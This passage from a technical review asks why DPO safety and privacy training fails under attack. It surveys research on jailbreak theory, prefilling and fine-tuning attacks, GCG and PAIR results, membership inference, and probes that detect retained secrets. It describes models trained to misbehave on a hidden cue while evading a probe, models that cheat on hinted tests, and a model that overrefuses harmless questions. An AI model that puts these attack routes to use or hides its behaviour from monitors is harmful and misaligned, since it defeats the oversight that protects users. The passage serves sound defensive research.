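
They treat the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

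Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

so text that is much more typical of the bad part makes the model continue in its manner. This is close to the account that Arora and colleagues later fitted to prompts filled with examples.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The bad part must stay bad after every prompt: on a scale from −1 to +1, its average sentence must score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$. It must also remain distinguishable from the good part, with an average KL divergence above some $d$ for each new sentence, however long the text becomes. (Wolf and colleagues write $\beta$ for $d$, but it has nothing to do with DPO's beta.) Then there is a prompt of

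$$\frac1d\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\Big)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$.

Making the bad part rare is a weak defence because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as its weight shrinks. If the bad part has a weight of one in a million, with $d$ at 5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, about four sentences are enough. If training divided that weight by another 150, the attacker would need only one more sentence. A protective system prompt also has a limited effect in this framework, since the attack has to grow only in proportion to the system prompt's length.

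Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, using prompts from a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, close to the three implied by their fitted values. In the same kind of test, they estimated that $d$ was five times larger for the chat model than for a model without safety training. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which could make it easier to trigger. They left the conjecture open, and it does not address DPO.

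The theorem makes much stronger assumptions than people imply when they summarise it as "any behaviour with nonzero probability can be triggered". A distribution can always be divided mathematically into two parts, but the bad part may not stay bad after every prompt, and the two parts may become harder to tell apart as the text grows. The theorem also covers only the next sentence after the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not isolate the bad part of a real model, so they used fine-tuned copies as stand-ins and tested agreeableness and anti-immigration views.

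The theorem is also harder to apply to secrets. Every language model gives some probability to every nine-digit number, including a Social Security number it has never processed, but an attacker can't use this alone to find out which number is correct. The theorem treats leaking as a general behaviour, and a model pushed into writing private-looking details may invent them. A prompt typical of the leaking part might already contain the secret, so the attacker would learn nothing new. The theorem is more relevant to forbidden content, because an attacker can often write examples of the unwanted behaviour without knowing the answer.

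### Evidence from trained models

Some experiments compare DPO with methods that have an explicit KL penalty, but they concern leaks of the preference data itself. They don't measure resistance to extraction prompts. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tried to identify the pairs used in training, as Yang and colleagues did. Their attack, PREMIA, gives each pair the score

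$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and guesses that pairs with high scores were in the training data. The table shows how often a training pair outscores an unused one (0.5 by chance). The Stack Exchange pairs rank answers to programming questions, and the IMDB pairs favour positive film reviews.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
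|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

DPO left a strong trace of the Stack Exchange pairs in both models, while PPO left almost none. On IMDB, DPO's trace nearly disappeared in the larger model, Mistral-7B. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the IMDB task being easier and requiring little memorisation, since Mistral-7B learned to rank over 90% of the pairs correctly within a fifth of one pass through the data.

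The comparison fits the claim that DPO overfits its pairs, but it can't show that the KL penalty causes the difference between DPO and PPO. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. PPO trains it on rewards from a second model, so the pairs reach it only indirectly, however strong the penalty is. The score is also close to the quantity that DPO optimises, which makes it especially good at detecting training by DPO. The theoretical argument sets beta to zero for both methods, which removes the penalty.

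A related risk concerns the preference label, the record of which answer somebody chose. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that the prompt and both answers may be public while the choice reveals a person's political or moral views. They show that the label affects the DPO gradient along a single direction, fixed by the text. Let

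$$v=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$ with the recorded label and $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,v$ with the label reversed. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the two gradients differ by $\beta v$. The PrivDPO method adds randomness along $v$ to hide which label was recorded.

This is one way DPO could memorise a label, but we can't tell from the size of one gradient step how easily an attacker could recover the label after training. For privacy pairs like those in the hospital study, the label isn't secret anyway, because the masked answer is always the preferred one.

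The best evidence on uncontrolled change comes from *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), which uses "leakage" in another sense. Usama and Qadir ask developers to declare in advance which inputs an update should affect. They define leakage as the rate at which decisions change on all other inputs, whether or not private information escapes. A medical update that alters a model's answers to legal questions counts as leaking even if the new answers are better.

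They tested 256 trained variants, including some trained with DPO, of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the test inputs were multiple-choice questions. The rate of unintended changes rose with the KL divergence from the original model on inputs outside the declared range, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When an update was meant to change one subject area or policy, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the intended range.

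The correlation is partly built in, because a model whose output probabilities have hardly moved can't change many confident decisions. It still shows that where a developer measures KL divergence matters, since a low figure on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a low figure on other prompts. When Usama and Qadir trained models to match the original model's decisions on unlabelled prompts in the format used after deployment, unintended changes fell three- to sevenfold for several kinds of update.

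For privacy training, however, low KL divergence on unfamiliar prompts can be the problem. If the reference model leaks under an attack and DPO barely changes its behaviour there, the trained model will leak too. The 1B hospital model seems closer to this case than to drift, because it produced about as many matched names as the supervised model under the recovery and document framings. The two models could still have given different answers, so the comparison should include the KL divergence between them on the attack prompts as well as their leakage rates. Drift is the likelier cause if the DPO model has moved far from the reference model and leaks more. If it has hardly moved and leaks about as much, a larger KL penalty would only keep it closer to a model that already leaks.

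## Explanation three: behaviour changes but the information stays

A model that differs little from its reference model probably still holds most of what the reference model learned. DPO trains only on the probabilities of answers, and its loss does not require the model to remove the information behind those answers.

Behaviour here means the answers a model gives, and representation means the information in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. To look for retained information, researchers compare the model's weights before and after training, train small classifiers called probes to read the information from its activations, and change its activations or weights to see whether the old behaviour returns.

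A model that has lost a patient's name can produce it only by guessing or by copying it from the prompt, so extracting memorised data requires the model to have retained it. But a model could also retain information in a form that no prompt brings out, so evidence of retention supports this explanation only if there is also evidence linking the retained information to prompts that extract it.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

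The best-known evidence concerns forbidden content rather than secrets. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce fewer insults and swear words, then examined what had changed inside it.

GPT-2 medium keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of its 24 layers reads this list and adds to it. Much of what a layer adds comes from 4,096 neurons. If $x$ is the residual stream, neuron $i$ adds

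$$\phi(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero. The key vector $k_i$ determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector $v_i$ determines which words become more likely when it is.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The probe defines a direction in the residual stream, and they kept the 128 value vectors that matched it most closely. The top ones promoted swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text from language models, subtracting one of these vectors at the last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that the vectors help cause toxic output.

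DPO lowered the score to 0.208. Each of its preference pairs contained two continuations of a Wikipedia sentence, an ordinary one marked as preferred and a toxic one marked as rejected. The effect carried over to test prompts quite unlike those sentences, which is more than the first explanation would predict. However, nobody had written the test prompts to defeat DPO.

The toxic vectors were still there afterwards. All the weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). But the toxic neurons had become less active, because small changes in the earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream consistently away from the toxic key vectors.

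Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, with an activation just below zero. DPO moved their value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the residual stream's shift away from toxicity. Because the activations were negative, they reversed the sign of this change, so thousands of these neurons each pushed the stream a little further from toxicity, while the model's ordinary predictions hardly changed.

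Lee and colleagues then restored the toxic behaviour by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before the edit.

By their definition, a neuron is triggered when $x\cdot k_i$ is positive. Multiplying $k_i$ by ten never changes the sign, so this edit doesn't enlarge the regions of activation space that trigger the toxic neurons, although they describe it that way. The same inputs trigger the neurons, only about ten times as strongly. The edit shows that the toxic vectors still work when amplified well beyond their original strength, but it doesn't show that DPO's shift has gone. Applying the same scaling to GPT-2 before DPO would help to check this. If toxicity there rose far above 0.453, the shift would still be suppressing some of it in the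 edited DPO model. In any case, an attacker who can only send prompts can't rescale key vectors.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, quieting those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on four models with activation patching. They took the model before DPO, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and measured how far toxicity fell. (They scored toxicity with a different classifier, so their GPT-2 figures differ from those above.)

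| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, and only 2 to 3% in Gemma and Llama. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. In each model, 52 to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the others contributed more, leaving a net reduction.

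Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons, those that moved away from toxicity, into four groups according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. Together, the groups contain more than half of the neurons studied. Patching all of them reproduces most or all of DPO's effect, as the table shows. This is evidence that the change is widespread, but not that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

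Both studies traced the shift in the residual stream to many small changes, and both found that the value vectors had barely changed. They differ on what the shift achieves, since quieting the toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked", so that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could bring them back. This is a prediction, because their experiments measure how toxicity falls, not how an attacker might raise it. A change spread over half the network might even be harder to undo than one that depends on a few neurons.

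### Whether a small change in weights is a shallow one

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length. Lee and colleagues gave 0.99 only as a lower limit for GPT-2, so the actual changes may have been much smaller. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the weights close to the originals, but short training with small steps would do the same, whatever the model was learning. It would help to compare this figure with the cosine similarity after training that is known to have added or removed a piece of knowledge.

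Small edits can destroy information. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), Rupa and Andy trained a toy model with about 810,000 weights to recall a secret number. When they zeroed the vectors that represent the secret's characters, the secret's probability fell by more than five orders of magnitude and a probe could no longer detect the secret. The edit changed very few weights, though it presumably spoiled every other use of those characters. Whether training has removed information depends on which weights it changes, which an average similarity doesn't show.

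### What a probe can detect

Other edits stopped the toy model from producing the secret without affecting the probe. Rupa and Andy traced recall to one of the model's 32 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Retraining part of that head cut the secret's probability from 1 to about 0.0000035, yet the probe still scored 100%. The model held only one secret, so the probe only had to distinguish one memorised text from other text, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

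A better test used a second toy model with nine secrets. The researchers trained the probe on some of the secrets and tested it on one it had not seen. As a baseline, which most such experiments lack, they trained a "teacher" model on the same opening words with random continuations, so that it had no secrets to remember. They then trained the nine-secret model to imitate the teacher. Its recall fell from 98% to almost nothing, but the probe scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the teacher. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one contains a trace of the secrets.

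After the edit to the attention head, a single step of training on the secret also restored its probability to above 90%. This fast recovery doesn't show that the secret had stayed in the model. The unedited model, which already knew the secret, took two steps on the same test, and there is no figure for how fast a model that had never held the secret would learn it. A model this small might learn a short string from nothing in a few steps.

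Training on unrelated text had no such effect. Over fifty steps, the edited model never gave the secret a probability above 0.26%, and a randomly initialised model stayed below 1.6%. So someone who already had the secret could easily restore the information, but ordinary further training did not recover it.

None of these experiments used DPO. The closest method Rupa and Andy tried was negative preference optimisation, which in effect keeps only the rejected answers from the DPO loss. It also stopped the model from stating the secret, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

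The same paper gives several reasons for caution about what such a probe measures, the first being that it can do surprisingly well even on an untrained network. On Pythia-70M, a small public model, the probe had to tell memorised passages such as software licences from paraphrases of them. Its accuracy was on average 0.32 higher across layers than in a control test, where it had to tell apart two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. The difference was still 0.19 when the same network had random weights and could not have memorised anything. However, the difference varies across layers in another way in the random network and disappears by the last layer, so readings from deeper layers are more trustworthy.

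The probe may also detect information the model doesn't use. Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M. The probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the passages, and the average probability of each token fell by about 11% at most. The information the probe detected was mostly separate from what the model used to recite the passages.

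Conversely, a model can recite text that a probe fails to recognise as memorised. When the researchers taught Pythia-70M a new string by fine-tuning, the probe trained on passages from the model's original training data scored at or very near chance on that string. The hospital model also learned from the letters during fine-tuning, so a probe built for other kinds of memorised text might miss the patients' names even if a prompt could extract them.

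A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information was erased. After one of the paper's own treatments, the probe misclassified every held-out passage, but reversing its answers would give a perfect score, so the information was still there. In another case, a linear probe's accuracy fell close to chance while a more flexible classifier still reached 79%.

Even a reliable probe detects only whether the model treats a given text as familiar. Its input already contains the memorised passage or its opening, and it doesn't supply information an attacker might want, such as a missing name.

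### Forbidden words and hidden cues

Retention is easier when the secret is in the prompt, because the model receives it each time. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models to describe a scene without mentioning a related concept, such as the Arctic without mentioning a white bear. The title refers to the finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

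When the prompt forbade the concept, mentions of it fell to zero, compared with 10% when the prompt left the concept out. Yet probes on Llama 3.1 8B detected the concept far more strongly with the instruction than without it. The generated text also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity score.

Much of the probe result is expected, because the instruction contains the forbidden word. The probes also detected the concept when the instruction only described it, which rules out simple word-matching, but the description still puts the concept's meaning in the prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Asking the model to include the concept produced a stronger signal than forbidding it, so the full white bear effect didn't appear. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational, and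 they suppressed the concept by instruction, not training, so the result doesn't bear directly on DPO. It does confirm that a model can still represent something it withholds, such as a password in a system prompt.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, found that either a model's behaviour or a probe's reading can change without the other. He trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a cue, such as a debug setting that led the model to disclose a memorised string, and then trained them so that a probe could no longer read the cue from their activations. In one model, the probe fell to chance, but the model still agreed with a false claim whenever the cue was present. In another, the misbehaviour stopped although the probe could apparently still read the cue. The paper is inconsistent about this second case, as a figure caption puts the probe near chance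 but the main text doesn't. Each result depends on a fixed test prompt, and the probe tested for the cue, not the memorised string, but the first case is enough to show that a model can still misbehave when a probe fails.

### From stored information to a working prompt

The studies discussed so far find retained information with tools that an ordinary attacker lacks. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used a method closer to an attack. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, enough to start a refusal, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

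The DPO loss permits this shortcut. The change in an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\Delta(y)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The margin depends only on such totals. With beta at 0.1, making the first token of the leaking answer 150 times less likely adds 0.5 to the margin, even if every later token is exactly as likely as before. If an attacker can then get the model past that first token, it will continue just as the reference model would. DPO also pushes down the later tokens of a rejected answer, but the push weakens once the margin is large, wherever the margin came from.

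Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B by comparing the base models with their safety-trained versions. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $y$ from another model, and at each position $k$ computed

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. This alone is weak evidence at best, because later tokens may be easier for any model to predict once a harmful answer has begun.

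They also changed the opening of the answer directly, which is stronger evidence. Starting the base models' answers with a few words of refusal cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1–16.4% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words. When they instead started the safety-trained models' answers with tokens from a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. This attack is practical because some interfaces let users write the start of an answer. Other attacks use a prompt to induce a compliant opening.

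Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had a similar effect. In six steps, it raised the safety-trained Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Relearning dangerous knowledge from scratch would presumably take longer, so most of it must have survived safety training.

These results reflect safety training as a whole, which may include DPO as only one part or not at all. They also apply better to refusals than to the masking of names. A refusal has a standard opening that an attacker can try to avoid, though developers can make that opening matter less by training on refusals that begin later. In the hospital study, the preferred answers put a mask wherever a name would occur, often mid-sentence, so there was no single opening to avoid.

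Jain and colleagues come closest to linking retained information with successful prompts. They examined activations in their artificial-language experiments, whereas Qi and colleagues measured only outputs. These experiments also bear on the first explanation. Jain and colleagues explain the safety change using a layer's null space, the set of inputs $h$ for which the layer's weight matrix $W$ gives $Wh=0$. The small weight changes from DPO and the other two methods moved unsafe inputs towards this null space, where the layer adds almost nothing. Safe inputs passed through as before, and safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

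Attack inputs stayed close to the safe cluster both when they used the unfamiliar task words described earlier and when they combined a forbidden task with a permitted one. This explains why the same small adjustment blocks plain unsafe requests but misses disguised ones.

In this case, the model retained the ability to carry out a task. Some tasks were forbidden on one kind of input but allowed on another, so the model had to keep the ability for its permitted uses. A patient's name has no permitted use in the hospital model, so DPO might treat it differently. Jain and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama, which again differ in far more than DPO. Similar activations also do not establish that the similarity causes the attack to succeed. Shifting an attack input's activations into the unsafe cluster would test this, because the model should then refuse if the similarity is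 the cause.

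## Does changing the training close the gap?

A developer can test the three explanations by changing the training. If attacks succeed because the training prompts don't cover them, a wider range of prompts should make the model more resistant to attacks it wasn't trained on. If the KL penalty is the problem, a different penalty or loss should help even with the same prompts. If attacks succeed because DPO leaves information in the model, neither change should be enough.

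The last prediction is the hardest to check because a large enough margin can offset any finite reference odds. Better training could therefore make leaks rare in a model that still holds the information.

### Attacks outside the training prompts

DPO can protect against some attacks without any attacks in its training pairs. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, trained Falcon 11B, a model from 2024, on 47,077 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The pairs came from a public safety dataset, and the researchers don't mention adding attack prompts. They then tested the model on about 14,000 direct harmful requests and 31,000 adversarial ones, with another model judging the answers. The last column compares the odds of a harmful answer before and after DPO:

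| Type of prompt | Harmful before DPO | Harmful after DPO | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 35.6% | 0.70% | 78 times |
| Text added at the end | 46.5% | 0.70% | 123 times |
| Text added at the start | 50.5% | 0.11% | about 930 times |
| Altered words | 30.1% | 0.51% | 84 times |
| Jailbreak | 61.5% | 3.05% | 51 times |

If attacks shrank the margin, DPO should have reduced the odds less under attack than on direct requests. That happened only with the jailbreaks, and the difference was small. The property-inference defence also kept some of its effect on prompts outside its training set.

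However, these attacks were weak. They came from a fixed benchmark, so nobody revised them after seeing the trained model refuse. They also had little effect on the model even before DPO. Requests with altered words drew fewer harmful answers than direct requests, so most of these attacks barely tested what happens when a prompt raises the reference odds. The tests also didn't check for needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

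The toxicity results have the same limitation. A fixed system prompt told the model to be toxic, and the two best preference-training methods, both variants of DPO, cut average toxicity from over 0.6 to under 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Alami and colleagues took the most toxic of 25 answers to each prompt, the average for those methods was as high as 0.25, so an attacker who can try repeatedly would do better than the lower average suggests.

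Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They included adversarial prompts in the DPO data and tested the trained model with attacks that adapt to it. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 2,000 prompts, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. Two fifths of their harmful prompt pool came from an automated search for prompts that worked against the starting model, covering ten kinds of risk and twelve attack styles.

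Kim and colleagues tested the trained models with four attacks. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request, and AutoDAN evolves attack prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. They optimised every attack except PAP directly against each trained model.

Raising the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the safety of the DPO models. This is indirect evidence against the idea that DPO only needs more adversarial prompts. It is indirect because the increase also added plain harmful requests, and there was no comparison with a dataset that had only plain requests. The same change made models trained with reinforcement learning safer, so the prompts contained something useful that DPO didn't use.

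### A different loss with the same pairs

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the loss but kept the prompts and answers fixed. They suspected that DPO overfits when one answer in a pair is much more predictable to the model than the other. To measure this difference, they estimated how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each answer's tokens. This reduction is $I_w$ for the preferred answer and $I_l$ for the rejected one.

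They first split the training pairs into a balanced half, where the two values were close, and an imbalanced half. DPO produced larger margins on the imbalanced pairs during training, yet the Mistral 7B model trained on them was less safe by 1.3 points on one set of harmful requests and 4 points on another. Larger margins on the training pairs therefore didn't make the model safer on other prompts.

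Balanced DPO replaces the usual margin with

$$m_B=\beta\big[\lambda_w\,\Delta(y_w)-\lambda_l\,\Delta(y_l)\big],$$

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}.$$

The weights always sum to 2, and $\alpha$ determines how much an imbalance changes them. Zhao and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.5$. At that value, if $I_w$ is twice $I_l$, the weights are about 0.52 and 1.48, so training pushes the preferred answer up about a third as hard as it pushes the rejected answer down. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each update close to that of ordinary DPO.

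They compared this with DPO and several other methods. Two of these, CPO and SimPO, don't use a reference model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, PAIR | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52.9% | 23.0% | 68% | 32.5% | 24.7% | 56% |
| DPO | 29.7% | 34.8% | 28% | 21.2% | 9.5% | 44% |
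| CPO | 48.6% | 50.7% | 80% | 29.2% | 83.2% | 58% |
| SimPO | 38.9% | 25.3% | 88% | 26.4% | 36.2% | 48% |
| Balanced DPO | 26.5% | 18.2% | 20% | 14.4% | 9.1% | 42% |

(The tests use different requests, so the figures are comparable down a column but not across a row.)

On Mistral, ordinary DPO made direct requests succeed less often and GCG succeed more often. Qwen 2 7B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the success rate falling from 19.5% to 16.0% on direct requests and rising from 2.6% to 6.5% under GCG. This resembles the pattern this report tries to explain, but for forbidden content rather than private data. However, DPO also cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 68% to 28%. PAIR adapted its requests to each model, whereas Zhao and colleagues prepared the GCG attack in advance and transferred it. DPO therefore protected Mistral better against the more adaptive attack,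 so its effect on one attack is a poor guide to its effect on another.

Balanced DPO removed the increase under GCG on both Mistral and Qwen, which supports the prediction that changing the loss can help even if the prompts stay the same. On Vicuna, however, it did about as well as ordinary DPO under GCG. The evidence from PAIR is also weaker, because the test had only 50 requests per model and balanced DPO beat ordinary DPO by just four requests on Mistral, two on Qwen and one on Vicuna. The published comparison includes no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these numbers vary by chance.

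Methods without a reference model, such as CPO and SimPO, are more relevant to the KL penalty. If drift from the reference model causes attacks to succeed, removing that model should make them succeed more often. CPO and SimPO did worse than DPO under attack in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three models and two attacks. In the most striking case, CPO on Vicuna slightly lowered the success rate of direct requests but raised that of GCG from 24.7% to 83.2%. In the Falcon study, 33.1% of attacks succeeded after training with a method that has no reference model, compared with 1.0% after DPO.

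This fits the drift argument, but these methods differ from DPO in other ways. For example, SimPO adjusts for answer length, and CPO adds a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. Both also did worse than DPO on direct requests for all three models, so they may have been less effective with the settings used.

IPO, which keeps the reference model but gives the margin a target, did better than DPO on Falcon. It cut the overall attack success rate to 0.07%, and its jailbreak rate was 0.01%, compared with 3.05% for DPO. In theory, the target should make IPO stop widening the margin earlier than DPO does. IPO might have done better because its target was high, or because DPO's training ended before its margins grew large.

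### The KL penalty before and after a secret is learned

None of those comparisons varied beta or the weight of a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$, but measured the effect only on direct requests.

In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied a KL penalty and measured how much training data could be extracted. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each one trains a copy on its own records and sends the updated weights to a server, which combines them. Guo and colleagues simulated four organisations over 60 rounds, mainly using the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence.

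They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\mu D,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the emails, $D$ is its KL divergence from its initial state, and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. They tried weights of 0.001 and 0.01 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. To extract emails, they either gave the model nothing but a start-of-text marker or supplied the first 80% of an email and asked for the rest. The stronger penalty made the output less similar to the training emails in both tests. It also left the model worse at fitting the data.

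Guo and colleagues applied their penalty while the model was learning the emails. The penalty reduced leakage by keeping the model near a version that had not yet trained on them, which limited what it learned. In the hospital study, DPO began after the model had trained on the letters, so the same kind of penalty would keep it near a version that might already have memorised them. The email result therefore doesn't show that a larger beta would make DPO leak less, and Guo and colleagues note that they didn't study DPO.

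In their other, more relevant experiment with safety training, they fine-tuned an already safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on private data. It leaked less than the version without safety training, but it still leaked, especially under an attack that exploits the federated process. A malicious participant compares successive versions of the shared model and favours tokens whose probability has just risen. Prior safety training therefore didn't prevent the model from learning private text that an attacker could recover. However, the hospital study did the safety training and fine-tuning in the opposite order, and the attacker here needs access to more than one version of the model.

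### Online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning can penalise bad answers that are missing from the preference data. If models leak because those answers are missing, models trained this way should leak less than models trained with DPO on the same prompts.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to such a comparison. They first used about 3,600 examples to teach the model to write out its reasoning before answering. From this model, they trained separate versions with DPO, further supervised training and reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computation. Their reinforcement-learning method, TARS, uses GRPO and rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.

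The DPO training used four preference pairs per prompt, formed from eight answers ranked with the same reward. It also included a supervised term that rewards the preferred answer. Such a term has prevented likelihood displacement elsewhere, so displacement is a less likely cause of DPO's poor result.

TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions, and DPO did worse. Reinforcement learning needs harmless questions in the training data because a model can otherwise learn to refuse them too. When Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts, it refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

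Online sampling alone doesn't explain the advantage. Kim and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and it did worse than TARS. Compared with the supervised reasoning model, it did better under PAIR but worse under GCG. The GCG result partly depends on the form of the answer, because the researchers aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning. Under this attack, TARS completed its reasoning in only 69% of responses, compared with 92% for the supervised model. Even so, its unfinished responses were safe 84% of the time, slightly more often than the supervised model's.

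TARS also has an explicit KL penalty, which DPO lacks, and its reward measures how good an answer is, whereas DPO uses only the ranking of answers. Kim and colleagues chose several parts of the training recipe because they helped TARS. They tried other settings for DPO and supervised training without solving the problem, but the comparison covers only one small model.

They also compared the models' internal representations of GCG prompts with those of harmless but suspicious-looking questions. They reduced the representations to two dimensions and measured how well a line separated the two groups. TARS separated them best. One would hope for this result if attacks succeed by resembling safe inputs, as they did in the artificial-language experiments. But the reduction to two dimensions can distort distances, and the measurement doesn't show that the separation makes the model safer.

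*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, but not with DPO. The researchers taught models to misbehave, trained the behaviour away, and checked whether further fine-tuning brought it back. In one setting, GPT-OSS-20B learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

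Their method, PEARL, is based on the idea that safety training often changes only the first few tokens. It cuts off recorded examples of bad behaviour at random points, has the model continue from there, and rewards it for recovering. It scores and trains only the new part of the answer. These are the cheating rates, measured as the share of questions that the model otherwise answered correctly but got wrong when given a hint:

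| Training | Immediately afterwards | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Ordinary GRPO was no more durable than supervised training here, so online sampling alone didn't improve durability. PEARL's advantage seems to come from practising recovery. In a second setting, where a model had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, PEARL was still more durable than GRPO even when both sampled 24 answers per prompt. But with the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised training resisted the 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did.

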